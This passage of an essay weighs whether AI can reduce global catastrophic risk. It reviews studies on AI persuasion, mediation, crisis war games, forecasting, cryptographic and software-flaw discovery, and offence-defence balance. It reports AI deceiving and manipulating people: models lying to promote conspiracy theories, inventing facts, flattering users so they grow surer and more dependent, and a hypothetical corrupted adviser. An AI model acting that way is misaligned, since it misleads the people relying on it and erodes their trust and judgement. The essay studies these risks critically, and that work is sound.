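The journal *Science* later warned readers of inconsistent screening and errors in the public data (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction was still about 20 per cent. The method also works on beliefs tied to party loyalty. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tried it on 1,802 Republicans who believed the 2020 presidential election was fraudulent, and those with the strongest beliefs changed their minds the most.

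Unfortunately, AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue either for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on the 100-point scale.

| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
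|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards, free to lie | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, free to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the model was free to lie, the truth had no clear advantage on average. A single instruction to be accurate gave the truth an advantage of more than two to one. A newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. So developers can make AI much better at spreading true beliefs than false ones, but someone who wants to spread false beliefs can use a different model.

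Politics is harder to judge because there is often no agreed truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training and instructions. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than one percentage point to its effect. The most persuasive instruction, to use plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

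When the models used more facts, they also made more mistakes. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the most persuasive combinations of methods, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got six or seven of them wrong, or nearly 30 per cent. The average across the whole study was about one wrong claim per conversation.

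The errors don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that an honest AI could persuade just as well as a dishonest one. But a company that trains a model only to persuade will probably get an inaccurate one, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

AI can now argue more persuasively than the best people researchers have been able to recruit, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested several models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise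 against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive.

In these experiments, the AI won because it could produce arguments faster than anyone could type them, not because it had a superhuman understanding of people. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

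### Getting people to act, and keep acting

Most of the effect fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A treaty or a pandemic programme needs support for many years, so a single conversation would do little for it. Frequent conversations might do more, but these experiments did not test that.

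Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, including one on nuclear disarmament. People who signed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 13 and 20 percentage points.

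Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions more than any other method but increased signing the least, raising the share who signed the petition by 16 percentage points. A mixture of techniques, such as appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step, raised it by 24 points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

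That matters for dangers that people understand but do little about. If the obstacle is a lack of will, as some critics of AI argue, an AI adviser that explains the danger more clearly may achieve less than one that helps worried people organise. But signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

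In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. One likely reason is that the experiments paid people to discuss politics with a stranger, often for a quarter of an hour, and few voters would do that unpaid. But covert campaigns are hard to detect, so the absence of evidence is only a moderately strong argument that AI persuasion doesn't work outside experiments.

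Governments might give an AI more attention than voters would. A president who consults one every morning gives it far more time than most voters would. But a president also has allies to keep, an election to win and intelligence reports that the AI may not have seen. Many other people must agree before a country signs a treaty or closes a laboratory. An average shift of a few points on a survey is very weak evidence of whether such a group would change its policy.

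### Advice that people want to hear

People may be readier to listen to an adviser because they choose to consult it. Some evidence on officials predates the current models. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert. They may have been unusually wary, because the experiment took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to investigate families who claimed childcare benefits.

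Flattery may be a bigger problem than distrust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers more highly.

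The conspiracy experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, people the model had misled found its arguments stronger and its manner more cooperative than people it had corrected did, and their trust in AI rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model seemed friendlier to the misled group because participants had picked theories they found half plausible, so a model that argued for the theory was agreeing with them.

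This casts doubt on the hope in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that competition will favour honest AI because users prefer it. Users may well prefer honesty when they can recognise it, but a leader who believes a rival is bluffing will probably be more impressed by an AI that agrees, and may learn the truth only after the war has started. Governments could reduce this danger by asking the AI for its assessment before telling it what the leader thinks, and by choosing advisers by their forecasting records.

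### Mediating between opponents

AI can mediate between people without trying to win them over to its own view. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the highest predicted support, collected criticisms and revised it.

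The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views often moved closer together during the process. The result also held in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

The result is promising, though 56 per cent is a narrow win and the human mediators were participants without professional training. The system also didn't check whether what people wrote was true. Most importantly, people gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas diplomats have to give up missiles or territory.

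AI could still help with that kind of bargaining by finding trades that people miss. Suppose two countries disagree about missile numbers and inspections. One values getting its way on missiles at 80 points and on inspections at 20, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 50 points, but if each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 80. Forethought suggests that AI could search a very large number of possible agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of each.

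The hard part of negotiating is learning what each government really wants, because both have reason to exaggerate. AI delegates that forget everything except the deal would help, provided both governments trusted them to forget.

### Crises

War games come closer to high-stakes decisions. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, then gave language models the same scenario. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and its instructions.

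When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the players agreed with one another far too readily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. This is a serious fault in an adviser on crises, because a leader needs to know how differently the other side might think.

Those models are now several generations old, so the exact results are weak evidence about current ones. Even with newer models, the design would show only how an AI might act if it were in charge, because the models take the players' places. It would not show whether an AI would make human leaders more careful. A better test would give half of the human teams an AI adviser and compare how often the two halves escalated, although the players would still know that nobody could die.

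Having less time to decide would make a real crisis even harder. In the 31-hour Cuban Missile Crisis that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. An AI could read every relevant document in that time, but Kennedy could not check its reasoning, so he would have to rely on whatever trust it had already earned.

### Checking that agreements are kept

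Verification can change what governments do without changing what they want. If each government were confident that it could catch others violating a ban on biological weapons, it would lose its main reason to cheat. The AI would not need to be persuasive, and governments could test it as an inspector before relying on it, for instance by hiding mock violations for it to find.

An AI that monitors compliance with a weapons treaty needs extraordinary accuracy. Suppose it monitors 1,000 laboratories, five of which are secretly making weapons. It detects 95 per cent of the violators but also wrongly accuses 2 per cent of the honest laboratories. It would correctly accuse about five laboratories and wrongly accuse about 20. Governments would soon ignore it, or use its mistakes as an excuse to leave the treaty. If it wrongly accused only one honest laboratory in 1,000, about five accusations in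 six would be correct.

Like Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine machines that would both check and enforce an agreement. Governments could set up these "treaty bots" to run indefinitely, even if every party came to regret the deal. Separating inspection from enforcement would avoid that danger and keep most of the benefit, because governments could still decide together what to do about a violation.

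### Too little influence and too much

AI can help with dangers that depend on people's choices only if people listen to it, but people who do whatever it recommends have stopped governing themselves, even if they still hold elections. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the larger danger may come after people solve alignment in a narrow sense, if they are not yet "philosophically competent" enough to handle powerful persuasion.

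MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that AI could argue well for even the wildest falsehoods. They also fear that people who know this will ignore any argument they can't refute, much as people who know about deepfakes can dismiss a genuine photograph. AI might then discover something that should change everyone's plans, such as a new kind of danger, without anyone taking the discovery seriously.

There isn't much sign of this resistance yet. The believers in the 2024 conspiracy study knew they were talking to a machine, and many changed their minds anyway. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method also works when people think the AI is a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI", which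 suggests that people are harder to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI, but can still be persuaded. However, the people in these studies had not yet lived through years of AI propaganda, and the worry is that this would make them more resistant.

An example shows why simply increasing or reducing AI's influence is the wrong goal. Suppose a government left to itself makes the right choice 70 per cent of the time. A reliable AI gives sound advice 90 per cent of the time, but one that somebody has secretly corrupted for their own purposes does so only 20 per cent of the time.

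| What the government does | Right choices with a reliable AI | Right choices with a corrupted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 70% | 70% |
| Follows half of it, sound or not | 80% | 45% |
| Follows all of it | 90% | 20% |
| Follows 90% of sound advice and 40% of unsound advice | 92% | 53% |

A government that listens more to its AI adviser does better if the AI is reliable and worse if it is corrupted. Being able to tell good advice from bad helps in both cases, but a government with a corrupted adviser is still worse off than one with no adviser.

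Current evidence suggests that people are bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the contest with the debaters, whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it. Those people could also decide which positions their models will argue for, and so gain influence over every dispute in which both sides use those models.

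We already follow doctors and engineers whose reasoning we can't check, generally without feeling any less free. But we can get a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere, and doctors who are often wrong lose patients or their licence. If one company's model advised most of the world's governments, a second opinion would often come from the same source.

### Telling advice from manipulation

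Accuracy alone doesn't stop an AI from misleading people, because it can choose which true statements to mention. Even when instructed to argue accurately, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by nearly five points. The theories were overwhelmingly false, but fact-checkers' software rated only about 6 per cent of GPT-4o's claims as false.

So an honest adviser would also have to include the facts that count against its recommendation. A government could test for this by asking the same model to argue the opposite case and checking whether the first answer left out anything important. Asking a model from a different company would be safer still, because the first model might leave out the same facts both times.

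Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that long, rapid messages leave people less chance to think of objections. An adviser that made three claims and waited for questions would probably be less persuasive than one that made 37, but the user could check all three. Users should also know who is paying for the advice and what the AI has been instructed to achieve. Participants in the debating contest did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine, or that it had been instructed to change their minds.

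These safeguards all take time, and would make AI less persuasive even when it was right. Those drawbacks are reasonable to accept for a treaty that governments will spend years negotiating. In a crisis that lasts a day or two, there may be no time to consult a second model or look up the facts, so leaders would need to have tested their AI advisers long before it began.

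## Whether AI can foresee dangers nobody has met before

Leaders can test an AI adviser on past and mock crises, but a new kind of danger has no past cases to test it on. Someone has to notice such a danger before anyone can defend against it, and faster science will produce new dangers sooner. An AI that dealt with every threat named in Ord's table would not have brought humanity to safety if it missed the next one.

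### A small model of new dangers

A simple model shows how good the noticing would have to be. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose that L new dangers arise per decade, and that people and their AI systems catch a share p of them in time. Each danger they miss destroys humanity with probability q. As long as the result is small, the risk per decade is about

L(1 − p)q

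If one new danger arises per decade, people catch 90 per cent of them, and one missed danger in ten is fatal, the risk is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent per decade. If science runs ten times faster and brings ten new dangers per decade, the risk rises to about 10 per cent. People would then have to catch 99 per cent of the dangers to keep the risk at 1 per cent.

Ord's estimate of a one in 30 risk per century from unforeseen dangers fits the same values of p and q if such a danger arises about once every 30 years. The very low risk that Thorstad's argument requires is much harder to reach. To reach 0.01 per cent per century, people would have to catch 99.99 per cent of new dangers if one arose each decade, and 99.999 per cent if ten did.

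Nobody knows how large a share AI could catch. The closest thing that researchers have measured is how well it forecasts ordinary events.

### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally good at predicting events. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of, for example, share prices. Scores run from 0 to 100 per cent, and an uninformed guess earns 50. Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the benchmark, reported that the superforecasters led in early July 2026 with 69.3, while its own model had 67.7.

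The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published the same month, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

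A series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old predictions by using new questions. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus compares the two teams. A score of zero means they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
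| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August AI held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus contest open to the public. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had thought a year earlier that AI could not compete.

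AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions of this kind, and most of the improvement came within a year. This makes AI more useful as an adviser, because many decisions about war and disease depend on fairly ordinary forecasts.

### Why this skill may not carry over

Metaculus gives two typical questions from the spring: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. For the first, a forecaster can start from Tesla's many earlier delivery reports. All the spring questions had answers by the end of May. A danger that nobody has met before has no earlier figures to start from, and it may take decades to appear.

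Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice for almost every tournament question, but not for the rare one where an invention overturns the status quo. A forecaster can win tournaments for years without facing such a question.

Average scores barely reflect this weakness. Many forecasting contests use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and what happened. Suppose a new technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and an AI puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. On average, that mistake worsens the score no more than saying 65 per cent on an ordinary question when the right answer is 60. Yet a government might reasonably ignore a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe but ban a technology with a 5 per cent chance.

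AI forecasters may also rely on other people's judgement, such as market prices, which don't exist for a danger no one has thought of. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but no better, and explained its forecasts largely by citing market prices. Nobody has shown whether the leading systems on ForecastBench depend on prices to the same extent.

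More capable models can be worse at some relevant forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studied quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them. Each model gave a best guess and a range of possible values. One test used unlabelled numbers from 1,339 seasons of measles in US states between 1928 and 1962. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64 between ability and accuracy) but less accurate twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The more capable models had detected the growth and set their upper estimates too high for most seasons. Scores for yes-or-no forecasts did not reveal the problem.

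The same thing happened with Covid cases, house prices and hyperinflation. When the researchers named the country the Covid figures came from, the more capable models did better again, but naming the subject did not help at all with hyperinflation. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

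These were false alarms, which are usually better than missed epidemics, but a government that had imposed several unnecessary lockdowns might ignore the next warning. The Covid result also suggests that the models do better with dangers they can recognise, which would make them less reliable for novel ones.

### Forecasting what an invention would do

An adviser on new technology would mostly have to answer conditional questions, such as how much more likely a pandemic becomes if a laboratory publishes a particular method. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at such questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than superforecasters and would improve gradually.

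These answers are hard to check because nobody can rerun history, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This is a clever way to test whether AI understands cause and effect, but the programmers wrote all of the game's dangers in advance, so the game can't show whether AI would notice a danger outside the rules.

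Forecasts about AI itself are a closer test of whether forecasters can foresee something new, and the record is poor. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. Alexander's examples include the summer of 2026, when they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, before the year ended. One example proves little, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, though Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. If forecasters do keep underestimating AI, the dangers it makes possible will also arrive sooner than they expect.

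Each of these tests begins with a question someone has already written, but with a truly new danger, thinking of the question may take most of the effort.

### What the HAWK case shows

AI can also search for dangers without being given a list of questions. In July 2026, an Anthropic model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that experts had reviewed for two years. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which is usually measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

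This is the best evidence so far that AI can catch a danger people have missed. The discovery came in time because nobody had deployed HAWK. If banks and governments had already relied on HAWK, they would have had to replace it everywhere before attackers made the same discovery.

It was still a familiar kind of danger. Cryptographers expect attacks on every new scheme, invite one another to try, and can check whether an attack works, so the researcher knew what to ask the model to look for. Nobody can ask in the same way whether a new material or form of entertainment will be ruinous in thirty years, because there is no agreed way to tell when the search has succeeded.

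Searching for weaknesses can also create danger, because anyone who learns of a flaw can exploit it until someone fixes it. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that, they say, pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, they did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

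The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) opposes a slowdown. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The value of a pause depends largely on how soon others would find the same flaws. If rivals are a year behind, a pause mostly wastes a year that defenders could have used for repairs, though secrecy is much more useful if rivals are ten years behind.

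### A century of ideas in ten years

HAWK's reviewers knew that it might have a flaw, but people may have no such warning of an unknown danger. Bernard lists the absence of unknown dangers as a separate condition for AI to end the period of peril, and Rethink Priorities gives two reasons to doubt that this condition holds. If technological progress has no limit, new threats may never stop appearing. If it has a limit, dangerous inventions that nobody has imagined may still appear before progress reaches it. A new danger could also make today's precautions irrelevant, or even harmful.

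In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. That decade would include the invention of nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, social media and deep learning, as well as new ideas such as Maoism, neoliberalism, game theory, animal rights and environmentalism. People would walk on the Moon in the middle of 1929, and 30 newly independent states would write their constitutions within a year.

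Someone in 1925 who tried to list the dangers of the coming century would have included poison gas, bombers and another great war. A few people might have added nuclear weapons, since H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but almost nobody would have included refrigerants. Manufacturers began to adopt CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 because these gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. Chemists did not warn that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, after measurements had shown them building up in the air.

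A capable AI could find many dangers that follow from known physics before anyone built the technology involved. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion power stations ever produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, however clean the stations were. A superintelligence might also have worked out the danger from CFCs, if someone had thought to ask where the gas goes when a refrigerator leaks. The dangers of political ideas are much harder to foresee, because an idea's effects depend on how millions of people respond to it, and those people may be responding to several other new ideas at the same time.

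The argument from unknown dangers doesn't show that humanity would be safer without AI, since people would go on inventing things anyway. Suppose 100 dangerous inventions are still to come, and p is 0.9 and q is 0.1 as before. Humanity then has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all, whether they arrive over a thousand years or over a hundred. If AI raised the share caught to 99 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent. In this version, faster invention does harm only if it leaves people less time to study each invention, so that they catch fewer, which could easily happen. If the share caught fell to 80 per cent, the chance would be about 13 per cent.

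### Protection that doesn't depend on foresight

People can also reduce q, the chance that a missed danger is fatal. If ten new dangers appear per decade and 90 per cent of them are caught, cutting q from 10 per cent to 1 per cent brings the risk back to 1 per cent per decade. Catching 99 per cent of the dangers while q stays at 10 per cent would have the same effect.

General resilience can help protect people from dangers that nobody has foreseen. Many such dangers would do damage in familiar ways, such as by ruining harvests, spreading disease or cutting off power, even if their causes were new. A food reserve can feed people after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an accident that nobody has imagined. Having factories in many places makes it easier to recover from any disaster that leaves some of them intact. AI could make these measures cheaper.

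Food reserves and other resilience measures would help much less against an opponent that adapts. A misaligned superintelligence could target the reserves, and an entrenched regime could use them to feed its police. Resilience works best against accidents and natural disasters, and less well against the dangers that Ord rates highest.

Another option is to release new technology more slowly, starting with a few users, who bear the risk but whose experience can warn everyone else. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, a year's trial with 1,000 people has only about a 10 per cent chance of producing even one case, while a trial with 100,000 will almost certainly produce at least one.

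Gradual release would not have revealed the danger from CFCs, because a few thousand refrigerators do no measurable harm to the ozone layer. It also fails when a single use is enough to cause disaster, as it might be with an engineered virus. And it delays useful inventions along with dangerous ones, and delaying a vaccine could lead to many deaths.

HAWK benefited from slow release as much as from a capable model, because the standards process had kept it out of use for years while people tried to break it. AI could shorten such reviews wherever a computer can check the result. A new signature scheme might need only a few weeks of attack by the strongest models available, but a gas that stays in the atmosphere for a century would still need years of measurement, no matter how capable the AI.

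## Whether defences can be built as fast as new threats

HAWK's designers could withdraw it because nobody was using it yet. Defenders usually have to protect systems that are already in use, such as hospital computers, while attackers' tools improve too. AI can speed up both attack and defence, so the outcome depends largely on which gains more.

The offence-defence balance is one way to measure whether defences can keep up with new threats. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines it as how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to expect a given degree of success. If an invader needs $3 million worth of forces to overcome $1 million worth of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. The ratio depends on who is attacking, how, and what they want, so no single balance applies to the whole world.

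The balance between attack and defence can change when both sides do more of the same, though people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. A country that can afford to wall off only half of its border gets little protection, because invaders will go round the wall. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and invasion becomes much harder.

### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

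Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program contains N undiscovered flaws, and attackers and defenders both search for them at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if they have found it and the defenders haven't. If attackers find A flaws and defenders find D, the expected number of useful flaws is

A × (N − D)/N

The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws if both sides search equally hard.

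| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders can each find only a few of the flaws in a piece of software, they mostly find different ones, so better tools give attackers more ways in. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, defenders know about so many that attackers struggle to find one that defenders have missed. AI that helped both sides equally could therefore make software less safe for a while and then much safer.

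The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. It also assumes that defenders make the effort, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that companies may not. If attackers go from finding 25 flaws to finding 75 while defenders stay at 25, the number of flaws useful to attackers rises from 19 to 56. But if both sides use similar AI, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

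In missile defence, there is probably no point at which more effort by both sides starts to favour the defender. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of success. On average, one missile gets through if the attacker fires ten, and 100 get through if it fires 1,000. In theory, enough interceptors could block every missile, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think the interceptors would get in one another's way before then. More effort eventually favours defenders only if they can cover every way an attacker could get in.

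### Software flaws are easier to find than to repair

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company didn't put it on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, and to more than 40 further organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

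Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had just paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are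 serious. Both save time for the people who check the results.

The people who check and repair software flaws are now the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) reports that it is easy to run many searches at once, and that checking, ranking and repairing the flaws has become the slow part. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, about one in eight, according to its public dashboard (2026). Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and others may have only just received their reports.

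Slow repairs could cancel much of the benefit predicted by Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which assumes that a flaw is harmless once defenders know about it. If both sides find 75 flaws out of 100 but defenders repair only an eighth of theirs, attackers have about 68 usable flaws, compared with about 19 if defenders repaired every flaw they found.

Repairs then have to reach every machine. A phone can install an update overnight, but a hospital scanner may run for fifteen years on software that its manufacturer no longer supports. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so machines that miss the update can be more vulnerable than before.

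Restricting access to a model gives defenders time only until other models catch up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. According to Uren, the agencies believe that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers could have been expected to match it by about November, when most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard still had no known repair.

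Some people thought the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model was exaggerated. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that security specialists had reacted in a more measured way than governments. The model's first month was quiet, but that is weak evidence that the alarm was exaggerated, because Anthropic had chosen who could use the model.

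### Proving that whole classes of flaws are absent

Defenders can avoid the race to find flaws by proving that a program has none of a certain kind. Programmers normally test software by feeding it huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes, but this can miss the one input that exposes a flaw. A mathematical proof covers every input, and a computer can check it. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and was about 200,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

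Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude turned existing tests into precise mathematical statements and proved them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, and that Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process and prepared fixes for them.

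The comparison with seL4 is impressive but a little unfair, because the seL4 team proved that its software does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program won't crash or misuse memory. A program that sent your password to a stranger could still pass. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover only 239 ways of running the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one type of chip. Claude did come closer to the seL4 result by proving that a compression program in Linux follows its published specification.

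In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing what the software should do and under what assumptions. Their employer sells verification, but their point is sound. An AI can prove that a bank's software follows its rules, and the rules may still let a thief empty an account. Even so, these proofs are the best example so far of AI giving defenders a lasting advantage. Once someone has proved that a library can't misuse memory, even a stronger attacking AI can't exploit memory errors in it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

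### How much AI raises the risk of an epidemic

Biological threats may be hard to defend against because nobody can prove that a human body has no weaknesses or repair it over the internet. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction AI may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

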